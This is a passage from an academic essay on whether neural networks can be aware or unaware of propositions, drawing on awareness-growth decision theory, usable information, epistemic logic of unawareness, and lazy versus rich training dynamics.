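De Canson's idea can be extended to networks, although she does not propose this extension. Let φ(x) be the activations that some layer produces for an input x. Two inputs are in the same cell if φ gives the same result for both. Every input belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells partition the inputs. The layer can express a proposition about the input if, within each cell, the proposition is true of every input or false of every input. Such a proposition can be true or false of each cell, so k cells give 2ᵏ propositions.

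Suppose a network is shown four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. A layer that distinguishes shape but not colour sorts them into two cells, circles and squares. It can express 2² = 4 propositions: "circle", "square", "circle or square" (always true) and the contradiction (always false). If the layer learns to distinguish colour too, it has four cells and can express 2⁴ = 16 propositions, including "red" and "blue square". The original four remain, but "circle" now covers two cells, red circles and blue circles. This is refinement as de Canson describes it.

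The extension also favours refinement over expansion, because new distinctions can only divide what a layer's cells already cover. A layer produces activations for every input it can receive, so its cells always cover the whole input space. A triangle shown to the shape-only network will fall in a cell with circles, a cell with squares or a cell of its own. The set of possible inputs therefore plays the role of de Canson's fixed space, but this does not give the network a credence in a catch-all. The propositions are also only about inputs, so no partition can separate two days on which the weather forecaster receives the same readings.

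Some networks learn by splitting categories. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. As such a network learns, its internal representations separate into broad categories first, then into narrower ones. For example, it might distinguish plants from animals before it distinguishes birds from fish. Its generalisations from one item to others also become more specific. A shallow network trained on the same data does not show this pattern.

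### Why exact distinguishability is too weak a test

However, a layer with random weights may already keep every input distinct. Suppose a unit receives two numbers, one for shape (0 for a circle, 1 for a square) and one for colour (0 for red, 1 for blue). If its random weights are 0.4 for shape and 0.9 for colour, and it outputs the weighted sum, the four pictures give 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3. Because these numbers all differ, the unit has four cells and all 16 propositions before any training. Two pictures would share a number only if one weight were exactly zero or the two weights were equal or exact opposites, which has probability zero when a program draws weights at random from a continuous range.

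Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for transformer language models. They considered the distance between the activations that a model computes at the end of two different prompts. This distance varies so regularly with the weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero total volume. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They also proved that gradient descent, under standard conditions, has zero probability of moving the weights into the zero-volume set. Different prompts therefore almost surely give different activations, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons across six language models, the researchers found no two different prompts with the same activations.

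The proof assumes smooth units. The weather forecaster's units output zero for every negative total, so they can merge different inputs, and rounding can too. But for the models that the theorem covers, the partition test gives an absurd result. If a model can receive N different prompts, its final activations have N cells and can express 2ᴺ propositions as soon as its weights are randomly initialized, and training adds none. To avoid returning to the fixed-space view, proponents of the concept-forming view have to ask whether anything can use the difference between 0.4 and 0.9.

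### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure of this. They begin with an observer who has limited means of prediction. The predictive family, V, is the set of prediction rules that the observer may use. The quantity H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. Surprise is the forecaster's loss again, here with base-2 logarithms so that the unit is the bit. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average surprise without X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

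I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Xu and colleagues also require that the observer always be free to ignore X, so usable information is never negative.

In the example with four pictures, let X be the unit's output, and suppose the four pictures are equally likely. Let V contain the rules that cut the number line at one point and give one probability on each side of the cut. Without X, the observer can do no better than even odds on colour or on shape, so the uncertainty about each is 1 bit. A cut at 0.65 separates red from blue perfectly, so X provides 1 bit of usable information about colour. Circles and squares alternate along the line, so the best cut for shape only isolates a picture at one end. For example, a cut at 0.2 isolates the red circle and leaves one circle and two squares on the other side. The average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, so X provides about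 0.31 bits of usable information about shape.

Shannon information, the standard measure, is 1 bit each for shape and colour, because an unlimited observer could learn which picture goes with each number. Processing X cannot increase its Shannon information, by a theorem called the data processing inequality, but it can increase usable information. Suppose a later step in the network subtracts 0.9 from every number above 0.65.

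| Picture | Unit's output | After the later step |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue circle | 0.9 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A cut at 0.2 now separates circles from squares, and the usable information about shape rises from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. The limited observer gains because "subtract, then cut" was not among her permitted rules, whereas an unlimited observer could have done the subtraction herself and gains nothing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code. If V contains every possible rule, usable information and Shannon information are equal.

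The concept-forming view can then say that a network becomes aware of shape when usable information about shape increases in the layers that feed later processing. Unlike Rule and Piantadosi's measure of concept possession, this standard also separates awareness growth from ordinary learning. If the weather forecaster is trained on a run of wet days, gradient descent may only raise the constant in its "rainy" output unit. The forecaster then gives rain a higher probability whatever the readings are, but the middle layer and the usable information in it stay the same. If training instead makes the middle layer register approaching fronts, usable information about fronts increases.

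*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that such gains matter. In Conway's Game of Life, the squares of a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Gliders do not appear in the rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could ignore gliders and run the rules forward, but an observer with limited computing power predicts better by learning what kinds of object there are and how they behave. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by learning only from the rules and from play against itself. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training program are both short. The paper proposes epiplexity as a measure of the structure that a limited learner can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training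 loss curve and the loss's final level.

On this view, the propositions a network can use may not fit together as decision theory requires. A single cut on the unit's original output can pick out "red circle" (at 0.2) or "blue square" (at 1.1), but no single cut can pick out "red circle or blue square". One cut can express only eight of the 16 propositions, and these eight are not closed under "or". If later layers can combine several cuts, the network can express all 16, but then one has to say how much combining counts as using a proposition. The alternative is to accept that a network's awareness state has gaps. De Canson concedes that real people also do not grasp all the logical relations that orthodox Bayesianism requires them to grasp.

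### Training also merges inputs

One objection is that training removes distinctions as well as adding them. The later step in the example made shape usable, but it also mapped the red circle and the blue circle to the same number. Usable information about colour fell from 1 bit to zero.

Something similar happens in real networks. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, count information as usable if a network's later layers could easily extract it. They estimate it by training a small separate network to predict a quantity from the activations. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures from ten numbered categories to predict only whether a picture's category number was odd or even. Early in training, usable information about the ten categories rose, although the task did not require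 it. Around the hundredth pass through the data, it fell until only the odd-or-even distinction was left. With large batches or a low learning rate, the information rose but did not fall. On a harder collection with 100 categories, the researchers saw no clear rise and fall.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained each network to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour. They then tested how well a linear decoder, which only weights and adds activations, could recover all three properties. The property a network had learned to classify by became easier to recover than before training, unless recovery was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to recover, though the decoder still did better than chance. In another experiment, shape and colour each predicted the correct label perfectly. The networks came to favour colour, and in some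 layers of one network shape was harder to recover than before training.

So training is not pure refinement. This makes it hard to apply de Canson's model or Steele and Stefánsson's directly, because both define growth as keeping every old proposition and adding more. A defender of the view can reply that awareness may grow in one respect while it shrinks in another. When people forget a concept, that does not show they never acquired it. The defender would say that the classifier in Kleinman and colleagues' experiment became aware of the ten categories and later lost them. This reply seems right, but it means giving up the idea that training makes a network more aware overall, and asking only about particular concepts over particular stretches of training.

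The loss need not be permanent either. If Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies to a model, training almost surely never gives two different prompts exactly the same representation. The prompts become harder for later processing to tell apart, but more training could reverse this.

### The answer depends on the readout

A more serious objection is that usable information depends on who or what is using it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something, but very little that is usable, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. Kleinman and colleagues used a small nonlinear decoder, and they point out that a linear or much larger one would also have been legitimate. As the decoder becomes more powerful, usable information approaches Shannon information, so with an unlimited decoder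 the network would again count as aware of everything from the start.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong in a common test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To know which part to replace, they need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that the activations keep different inputs distinct. They also found maps that made language models with random weights pass the test perfectly on a task the models could not do, which was to work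 out which person in a sentence is the indirect object.

Requiring the readout to be linear helps, but doesn't solve the problem. Hermann and Lampinen's linear decoders recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, and shape and texture well above chance. By a linear standard, that network was aware of colour before it had learned anything. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also find features that play no part in a network's behaviour. In its example, one direction encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. A linear map can blend that direction with the direction of a neuron that has no effect on the output. Changing the blended feature then changes the verb, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses whatever that neuron encodes.

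The best reply is to require that the network's own later layers be able to use the concept. In an untrained network these layers also have random weights, so colour may influence their output, but they are not organised to use it. Hermann and Lampinen's decoder could recover colour because they had trained it on examples labelled with the correct colours, so part of the ability belonged to the decoder. By this stricter standard, the untrained network is not aware of colour, and it becomes aware when its later layers come to rely on colour to do something. The drawback is that the standard excludes concepts that only a particular prompt or a little further training would bring out, which is why experiments on hidden capabilities matter to this view. Anyone who wants to include such concepts has to state how they are to be elicited.

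Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough to match the language models to the algorithm perfectly. So even if some map always exists, researchers can track how complex it needs to be without choosing a single correct readout. A fall in that complexity would be evidence of a concept becoming more accessible, though not of a moment when the network first had it.

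Whether a person is aware of something also depends on the standard used. De Canson notes that philosophers sometimes use "awareness" to mean what a person is thinking about and sometimes whatever she can understand or articulate, so the tenant is unaware of the sale by the first standard and aware of it by the second. But people roughly agree on how much prompting someone can get and still count as having had the idea all along. No such agreement exists for networks, so the claim that a network has become aware of colour is incomplete without a specified readout.

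## The view that unawareness does not apply to networks

If a claim about a network's awareness is incomplete until someone chooses a readout, a sceptic may conclude that there is no fact about whether the network is aware. On this view, networks are neither aware nor unaware of anything, because they do not entertain propositions. A sceptic can draw support from the philosophy of mind, the logic of unawareness, and programs that researchers built to start out unaware. The researchers behind this work do not draw sceptical conclusions about networks, so the sceptical arguments are reconstructions from it.

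### Attitudes to possibilities nobody has considered

In The Other Tenant, a case from Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, and you know that Bob is a tenant. So you have a credence of 0.5 that the singer is the landlord, 0.5 that it is Bob, and 0.5 that it is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that another tenant might live there.

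Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that keeps the ratios between old credences fixed, gives the new possibility zero credence. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal credences, so they must stay equal. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the other tenant must get zero. Applying the rule only to incompatible possibilities gives the same result. "The landlord" and "a tenant" must stay equal, and one of them must be true, so each gets 0.5. "Bob" must stay equal to "the landlord", so it also gets 0.5, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

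Steele and Stefánsson designed a narrower version of the rule for other problem cases. It fixes the ratio between two old propositions only if both are incompatible with the new one, or if supposing the new one true would leave their ratio unchanged. This version works well in the singer example. "The landlord" and "Bob" remain equally likely, each losing some credence to the other tenant, and "a tenant" becomes more likely than "the landlord".

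The narrower rule fails in The Other Tails, although that case has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of "heads", "tails" and "lion". Then you become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. "Heads" and "lion" are both incompatible with "Stonehenge", so the rule keeps your credences in them equal. If your credence in "Stonehenge" is 0.2, your credences in "heads" and "lion" drop to 0.4 each, and your credence in "tails" rises to 0.6, which is absurd for a fair coin. The credence you give to "Stonehenge" should come only from "lion".

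The table shows sensible credences for both cases. The exact shares for the new possibilities are only illustrations.

| The Other Tenant | Before | After | The Other Tails | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | none | 0.2 | Stonehenge | none | 0.1 |
| A tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

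The "before" columns are identical, so no rule that depends only on the credences in them can give the right answer in both cases. A defender of reverse Bayesianism might say that "a tenant" means something new once you have thought of the other tenant, so there is no old ratio to preserve. But Mahtani warns that the rule would have no content if every growth in awareness produced a new set of propositions.

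Mahtani changes the story to find what else matters. You run the kitchen tap, which disturbs the shower, and the singer shouts at the landlord to fix the water because "Bob and I are your tenants". You are mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you are a close friend who has often stayed in this small, homely flat and never heard of anyone else living there. In both versions, it had not occurred to you that someone else might live there. If you had no attitude at all to that possibility, your state of mind could not explain why your reactions differ.

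Mahtani leaves two explanations open. Perhaps you had a credence in another tenant all along, which would have shown if someone had offered you a bet. In that case the example involves no unawareness. Or perhaps you had some other dispositional attitude, which shows in how you would react even though you have never considered the proposition. Unconsidered attitudes are common. For example, people believe that giraffes are mammals even while thinking about something else. If you had credences all along and new evidence prompted the thought, ordinary conditionalization can handle both cases. An unfamiliar tone in the singing makes it more likely that a tenant is in the shower, but catching sight of a Stonehenge coin does not make tails more likely.

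### Whether a network has such attitudes throughout

One can extend this argument to a language model, though Mahtani does not. Suppose the model receives a description of the flat followed by the singer's shout, and we add up the loss over the words of the shout. If the shout has a probability of one in a thousand after a description of shared accommodation and one in a million after a description of the homely flat, the losses are about 6.9 and 13.8. In this sense, the model is twice as surprised in the homely flat, although the description never mentioned another tenant. Since softmax never yields an exact zero, the model has some such reaction to every sentence it can encode, at every stage of training. If such a reaction is enough for an attitude, the model has an attitude to everything it can encode, and the sceptic concludes that no network could ever be unaware.

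But Mahtani infers an attitude from a difference between reactions, and an untrained network's reactions don't differ in a way that calls for this explanation. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments gives each fragment a probability of very roughly one in 50,000. Its loss is about 10.8 per fragment whether the flat is shared or homely, and would be much the same if someone shuffled the words of the shout. Only training makes its reaction depend on who is likely to live in the flat. On a dispositional account, therefore, the network changes during training, much as it does on the concept-forming view.

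Mahtani also does not extend her claim to radically new concepts, transformative experiences or childhood learning, and training from random weights is closer to childhood learning than to a guest's sudden thought about a flat. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish between failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to conceive of it, and being unable to process a sentence about it. Mahtani's guest only fails to attend, since she would understand "there is another tenant" at once. John Snow lacked the concept of the cholera bacillus, and anyone offering him a bet on it would first have had to teach him the concept.

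The argument from dispositions is persuasive for a trained model that already has the relevant concepts. It would be odd to call such a model unaware of another tenant just because no prompt has mentioned one. But the argument doesn't show that the model had those concepts before training.

### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

The sceptic can also appeal to the mathematics of knowledge. Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each of which settles every relevant question. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. For each event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, begin with three axioms:

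- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, though she may know that she is unaware of something.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

These sound modest, but together they have a drastic consequence:

1. Suppose an agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U(E), the event of her being unaware of E.
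2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), she does not know that she does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U(E). So "she does not know U(E)" is true in every state, which makes it the same event as Ω, the set of all states.
4. It follows that she does not know Ω. But to know Ω is only to know what is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not".

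Economists normally assume that agents know Ω in every state, so no agent is ever unaware of anything. If we assume only that an agent who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, then an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing, because every event implies Ω. Dekel and colleagues also try a weaker assumption, that anyone who is aware of rain knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

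Their Sherlock Holmes example shows how an earlier attempt to model unawareness goes wrong. The dog would bark at a human intruder, and the cat would howl at a canine one. On a quiet night there was no intruder, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a canine intruder or none. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, which looks like unawareness. But this happens only when there was no intruder, so the model treats "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there was no intruder" as the same event. Watson is aware of the possibility that there was no intruder, so in this model he is aware of precisely what he is unaware of.

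A state space is "standard" in this sense if it satisfies two assumptions. Real states requires every proposition to be either true or false in every state. Event sufficiency requires that if two propositions are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent who is aware of one is aware of the other. Dekel and colleagues think the problem is that each state serves as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. An agent who has never thought of a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

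To apply the result to a network, a sceptic can take the states to be the network's possible inputs. The layer that distinguishes shape but not colour has fixed weights, so if it is unaware of "red" when it receives one picture, it is unaware of "red" when it receives any other. U(red) then contains every picture, so it equals Ω. KU introspection rules out knowledge of U(red), and hence of Ω. If the layer also knows whatever follows from what it knows, it knows nothing, not even that a picture shows a circle. The sceptic concludes that we can describe a network as having knowledge or as being unaware, but not both.

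### Models that allow unawareness and whether they fit a network

Computer scientists had a way around the problem before economists proved that the problem existed. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed a logic in which, roughly, an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. In the full 1988 version, the modeller lists the sentences the agent is aware of in each state. Explicit knowledge is defined as implicit knowledge plus awareness, and *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) still uses this definition. The model gives up event sufficiency because the modeller's list can be arbitrary. It may include "it is raining" but leave out "it is raining, and either there is a bacillus in the well or there is not", although the two sentences are true in the same states.

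In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) give up real states instead. They use many state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. In their example, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but unaware of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware only of the innovation. The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. The owner's space has two, "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit", and the innovation is neither true nor false in either, so the owner is unaware of it. This model satisfies all three axioms without making unawareness trivial.

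The model's collection of spaces seems to suit a network, but the rest of the model fits less well. The layer that distinguishes only shape would have a space with two states, circle and square, in which "red" is neither true nor false. Once training makes colour usable, the layer would move to a space with four states. However, Heifetz and colleagues also assume that agents know only truths and know what they are aware of, whereas a classifier makes mistakes and need not represent anything about itself. Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* allows for mistakes by replacing knowledge with probabilities, but it derives those probabilities from an agent's choices between bets, which an image classifier does not make.

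In Heifetz and colleagues' model, an agent who is aware of two events is also aware of every combination of them. Fagin and Halpern's lists have fewer requirements, so they can describe gaps like the one in the last section, where a single cut could pick out "red circle" and "blue square" but not "red circle or blue square".

However, in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) regard Fagin and Halpern's model as best interpreted from an outside modeller's perspective. Parts of the other model can represent how things look to the agents themselves. The sceptic can say that if a network has no perspective of its own, only the outside description applies to it, and "unaware" is merely a label for sentences that failed a researcher's test.

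A sceptic can draw a similar argument from Schipper's work. A modeller can merge all the spaces into one and assign probability zero to every state the agent does not reason about. The merged model predicts exactly the same choices as the model with separate spaces. Schipper rejects the merged model as an account of the agent's own beliefs, since nobody could sensibly say of herself that she gives an event probability zero because she is unaware of it. A sceptic may answer that a network has no beliefs of its own to misrepresent.

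Yet unawareness need not involve a point of view. Fagin and Halpern intended their logics for "humans (or machines)" with limited powers of reasoning. One interpretation they suggest, which Fritz and Lederman quote, is that an agent is aware of a formula if it can compute, within a given amount of time or space, whether the formula is true. Once someone sets the limit, whether a network can do this is a fact about the network.

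Schipper also gives an example of how unawareness could show in behaviour. The buyer of a firm can choose between three contracts:

- Under contract 1, the buyer is responsible for a possible lawsuit.
- Under contract 2, the seller is responsible for it.
- Contract 3 is like contract 2, but the buyer also pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who assigns probability zero to the lawsuit may be indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but will object to the extra payment in contract 3. A buyer who is indifferent between all three must be unaware of the lawsuit. One could offer the same choice to a network that makes decisions. But a contract can alert the buyer to the lawsuit, just as a bet would alert the tenant, and a language model that reads a contract processes every clause.

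The impossibility result is also weaker than it looks. Fritz and Lederman point out that the arguments for the three axioms support them only in real states, which represent situations the model is meant to describe. A model may contain other states just to represent what an agent does not know. For example, a model meant to predict what someone will do after a coin lands heads still needs a "tails" state to show that she does not know the result. Dekel and colleagues' own alternative lets even "p or not p" fail in these other states, so they can hardly insist that their axioms hold there. If the axioms have to hold only in real states, standard models can represent unawareness.

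The models that Fritz and Lederman propose are close to the partition test from the last section. Each state has its own partition of all the states, and the agent is aware of any event made up of whole cells. One of their examples has four states, 1 to 4. In state 1, the cells are {1} and {2, 3, 4}, so the agent is aware of four of the 16 events and unaware of the other 12. She also knows in state 1 that she is unaware of something, but not what it is. All three axioms hold there.

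If the states are only a list of inputs, a network with fixed weights has the same partition in every state. A similar model of a network would need states that also record how the network sorts its inputs, which changes during training. One could instead keep the list of inputs and require only the first half of plausibility, that an agent who is unaware of something does not know it. The second half and the two introspection axioms concern an agent's grasp of her own knowledge and awareness, so there is little reason to impose them on a classifier that represents neither. Fritz and Lederman doubt that the three axioms suit every notion of awareness.

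Fritz and Lederman prove another impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in real states. It assumes that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q, and that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p. They reject the first assumption when awareness means attending or conceiving, and the shape-only layer illustrates why. The layer can express the contradiction "circle and not circle", which is true of no picture. In a state space, this is the same event as "red and not red", so the layer can express that too, even though it cannot express "red". The mathematics therefore gives no general reason to deny that a network can be unaware.

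### A program that asks for new variables

Some programs can be unaware in a sense that is easy to check. *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that makes decisions with an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the relevant facts, the available actions and the reward, and arrows for what depends on what. In a medical example, the agent observes whether a patient has a certain gene, then chooses a cream and a drug, and its reward depends on the disease and the side effects. An agent that is unaware of the gene has no node for it and cannot observe it, and one that is unaware of the cream cannot prescribe it.

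The agent learns from its own trials and from an expert, who never makes mistakes and communicates in a formal language. If the agent performs badly enough for long enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to the agent. The expert's advice may also seem to conflict, for example if it recommended the drug once and the cream another time, although everything the agent could observe was the same. The agent then asks which fact differed, and the answer may introduce the gene. It also asks for help when the variables it has cannot account for its rewards, or when a supposedly relevant variable appears to affect nothing.

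When an agent discovers a new fact, it has no record of that fact's past values. Innes and Lascarides's agent therefore discards its old trials but uses what it learned from them as a starting point for the larger diagram. In the experiments, if the agent had been comparing several sets of possible causes for, say, a side effect, each set kept about nine tenths of its probability, and the other tenth went to the same set with the new variable added. The old sets therefore kept roughly the same relative probabilities, in the spirit of reverse Bayesianism. A new action is easier to add because the agent could not have taken it before, so it can enter the default value in all its old records.

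Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables, averaging the results over 100 repetitions. The agent began with one action and one outcome, had 5,000 trials and acted at random in a tenth of them. It learned optimal behaviour on all three problems, and faster than a version that discarded everything it had learned whenever it discovered something. With a more tolerant expert, it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the expert never mentioned the last few actions that would have helped a little.

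Innes and Lascarides considered using a neural network's hidden layers instead, but work on such networks did not then address how to adapt what a network has learned when a new action turns up. More importantly, hidden layers are not tied to concepts with explicit meanings, so the agent cannot easily justify its decisions or explain the limits of its understanding to someone who could help. A sceptic could add that being unaware of the gene in an influence diagram means having no node for it, and that nothing in a neural network corresponds to a missing node.

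The complaint about new actions applies more to the networks engineers have built than to those they could build. An engineer can add an output unit to a network, and softmax then treats the old outputs much as reverse Bayesianism does. Softmax raises e to the power of each output's total and divides each result by their sum. If the weather forecaster gains a fifth output for mist and nothing else changes, the sum grows, so the four old probabilities shrink but keep the same ratios to one another. The network would still need further training to find good weights for the new output.

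The complaint about meaning shows that networks are bad at reporting what they are unaware of, but they may still be unaware of things. By KU introspection, no agent can name a particular thing she is unaware of. The tenant who has never thought that the owner might sell her flat could not have listed that possibility either. Influence diagrams make unawareness easy to inspect, but we call people unaware without having such a diagram of them.

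### Awareness as the domain of a value function

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that looks easier to apply to networks. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act in each state of its environment. One value function estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from each state, and another estimates this for each action in each state. Zhu and colleagues define the states the agent is aware of as the domain of these functions, which is the set of states for which they give a value. They compare the agent to a spacecraft that leaves its home planet for places where it has no values to guide it.

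When the agent reaches an unknown state, it gives that state the average value of the states it already knows. If the known values are 2, 4 and 9, the new state starts at 5, and ordinary learning then adjusts it. Zhu and colleagues choose the average because the agent has no information about the new state. Their method also relies on estimates that are not too low, so they assume that an unknown state's value is, with high probability, no higher than this average.

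They also assume that every action has at least a small chance of leading to any state. Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent with T episodes of experience will, with high probability, become aware of every state within the first √T episodes, or the first 100 out of 10,000. The total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions, where the agent stores values separately for each state.

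Storing each value separately makes this kind of unawareness possible. Suppose a robot has visited 300 squares on a grid of 100 by 100. A table of values has 300 entries, so the robot is unaware of the other 9,700 squares. Now suppose the table is replaced with a network that takes a square's two coordinates and outputs a value. The network gives a value for (97, 3) even if the robot has never been there, and it did so even when its weights were random. The domain of its value function is every pair of coordinates it can encode, so by Zhu and colleagues' definition, the robot is aware of the whole grid from the start. Because no square is ever new, the step that assigns an average value never runs. A sceptic can conclude that unawareness was a by-product of keeping the values in a table.

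Even with a table, the difference between the two conditions is slight. In an unknown state, the agent chooses the action with the highest average value across the states it knows, so, as Zhu and colleagues note, it effectively has a policy for the entire state space. For their proofs, they also extend the value functions to every state by filling in the averages. Someone watching the robot arrive at a new square could not tell whether the table had no entry for that square or an entry equal to the average.

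But the domain of a function shows only which inputs it accepts. The robot's network would also give a value for (250, −40), which is not on the grid, so it makes more sense to ask what the value depends on. Suppose squares are worth less the further they are from a charging point. With random weights, the network's value for (97, 3) is unrelated to that distance. After training on the 300 visited squares, the network may give (97, 3) a low value because it is far from the charging point. The network's domain has stayed the same, but the network can now use a property that it could not use before. It can apply that property at once to thousands of squares the robot has never visited, whereas a table has to add squares one at a time.

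## Whether training creates new features or selects existing ones

Before training taught the robot's network to use distance from the charging point, the network might already have had a feature that tracked this distance. Training would then only have had to give that feature more influence over the output. Alternatively, the network might have had no such feature, and training built one. The first case resembles updating over a fixed list, with features in place of hypotheses, and so favours the fixed-space view. The second looks more like gaining a possibility, and so favours the concept-forming view.

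Neither finding alone would settle the dispute. Perfors's regress also applies to a network that builds features, because its architecture and learning rule determine which features it can build. If training only selects features, a defender of the concept-forming view can still say that a network gains a concept when its later layers start to use a feature they had ignored. But if selection explained all learning, the fixed list would describe how networks learn as well as what they can compute.

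### Lazy training, where the list really is fixed

In one kind of training, the features hardly change at all. Let θ₀ be a network's starting weights and θ its current ones. For an input x, let ∇f(x; θ₀) be the list of slopes at the starting weights, one per weight, but of the output instead of the loss. In "lazy" training, the following approximation holds throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

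The dot means multiplying each slope by the change in its weight and adding up the results. The slopes depend on the input but not on the current weights, so training only changes how much each slope contributes. Researchers call these slopes features, although they are not activations. In lazy training, the activations barely change either.

A network can learn while its features barely change. Suppose a network with two weights, a and w, computes a·w·x. Both weights start at 1, so for x = 2 it computes 2, and the slope for each weight is also 2. Suppose the correct output is 2, and an engineer subtracts the starting value so that the output begins at 0. Then a·w must double. If the two weights grow equally, each reaches about 1.41 and the slopes rise from 2 to 2.83. Now suppose the engineer also multiplies the output by 1,000. Each weight only has to reach about 1.0005, and the slopes of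 a·w·x rise to just 2.001. The output has changed as much as before, but the features are almost the same. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists other ways to make training lazier, such as using a very wide network or large starting weights.

A lazy network also generalises in a fixed way. The neural tangent kernel compares the slopes for two inputs:

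K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The larger this number, the more a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If the starting weights make the kernel small for two blue pictures, training on one will have little effect on the output for the other, and in a lazy network, training cannot make the kernel larger.

Features do change in "rich" training, and this affects performance on tasks that depend on an abstract relation. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to judge whether two symbols were the same. One good solution gives a unit equal and opposite weights for the two symbols, so that identical symbols cancel out. Rich networks learned weights with this kind of structure and, given enough training symbols, judged new symbols as well as possible. Lazy networks could not learn the structure and relied instead on statistical associations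 that took far more data to learn. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) found a similar contrast on a continuous version of XOR, where rich networks generalised to a region of inputs held back during training and lazy networks did not.

Learning in a lazy network is therefore close to what the fixed-space view describes. The network only loosely resembles a Bayesian agent, because slopes are not propositions and their coefficients, unlike probabilities, can be negative and need not sum to 1. But if all networks were lazy, there would be little reason to say that training forms concepts.

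### How researchers measure feature change

No real network is perfectly lazy, because the strict definition assumes unlimited width. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that any finite network trivially learns some features, so they use two measures of how much the features change.

One measure compares how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs before and after a stretch of training. The other measure records which units are above zero for each input. For the weather forecaster's five middle units and 100 days of readings, that makes 500 on-or-off entries. If 50 flip during training, a tenth of the pattern has changed.

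Rotations don't affect the similarity measure. If training rotated a layer's whole activation space, every feature would point in a new direction, but any two inputs would be as similar as before. The measure would be zero, which seems right, because the layer would represent no new distinctions.

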